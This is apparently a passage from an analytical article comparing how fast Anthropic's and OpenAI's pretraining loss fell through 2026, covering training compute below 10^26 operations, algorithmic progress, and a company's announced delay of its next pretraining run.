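Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the latest unreleased model. The last rate is about two and a half times the first, a much smaller speed-up than OpenAI's. The speed-up may be smaller still, because the chart places the unreleased models earlier than it would if Anthropic dated them by release.

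Anthropic's steadier record supports the idea that OpenAI's long flat stretch had causes particular to OpenAI. Anthropic's base models improved in every year for which there are figures on both sides, though they too did not improve across three Sonnet models. Losses fell faster in 2026 than before in both series. Anthropic did not test on OpenAI's code, so the faster fall is unlikely to be only an artefact of that snapshot. A shared shift towards training on code could still explain part of it if Anthropic's test text also contains a lot of code.

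Loss and the AECI also moved together only loosely in Anthropic's comparison of models within a single year. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the November model, the loss fell by 0.012, six times as much, but the AECI rose 6.9 points, about one and a half times as much. Kaplan still regards loss as an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to treating it as a measure of the finished product.

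Although the compute axis is missing, Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. By outside estimates, 10^26 operations is less than five times the compute used to train GPT-4 and less than half that used for GPT-4.5. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, although it would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

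Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the figure, and the company has a stake in it. Since June it had been urging lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for safety laws from 10^26 operations to 10^25, and frontier models that fall below the existing threshold are its best argument. But the claim is specific, and two senior people made it publicly soon after the company listed on the stock market. If it is true, Anthropic's base models improved during 2026 mostly through better data and methods, with little help from larger runs. Pretraining was improving again, but without a return to the scaling of 2020 to 2024.

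Researchers disagree about how much a better base model still helps. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human. Pachocki expects new abilities to come mainly from lower loss. Anthropic considers pretraining important enough to delay. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six weeks before pretraining its next frontier model, to work on alignment and on protecting the model from theft. If Anthropic's pretraining loss does not improve in early 2027, the delay will be one of the reasons.
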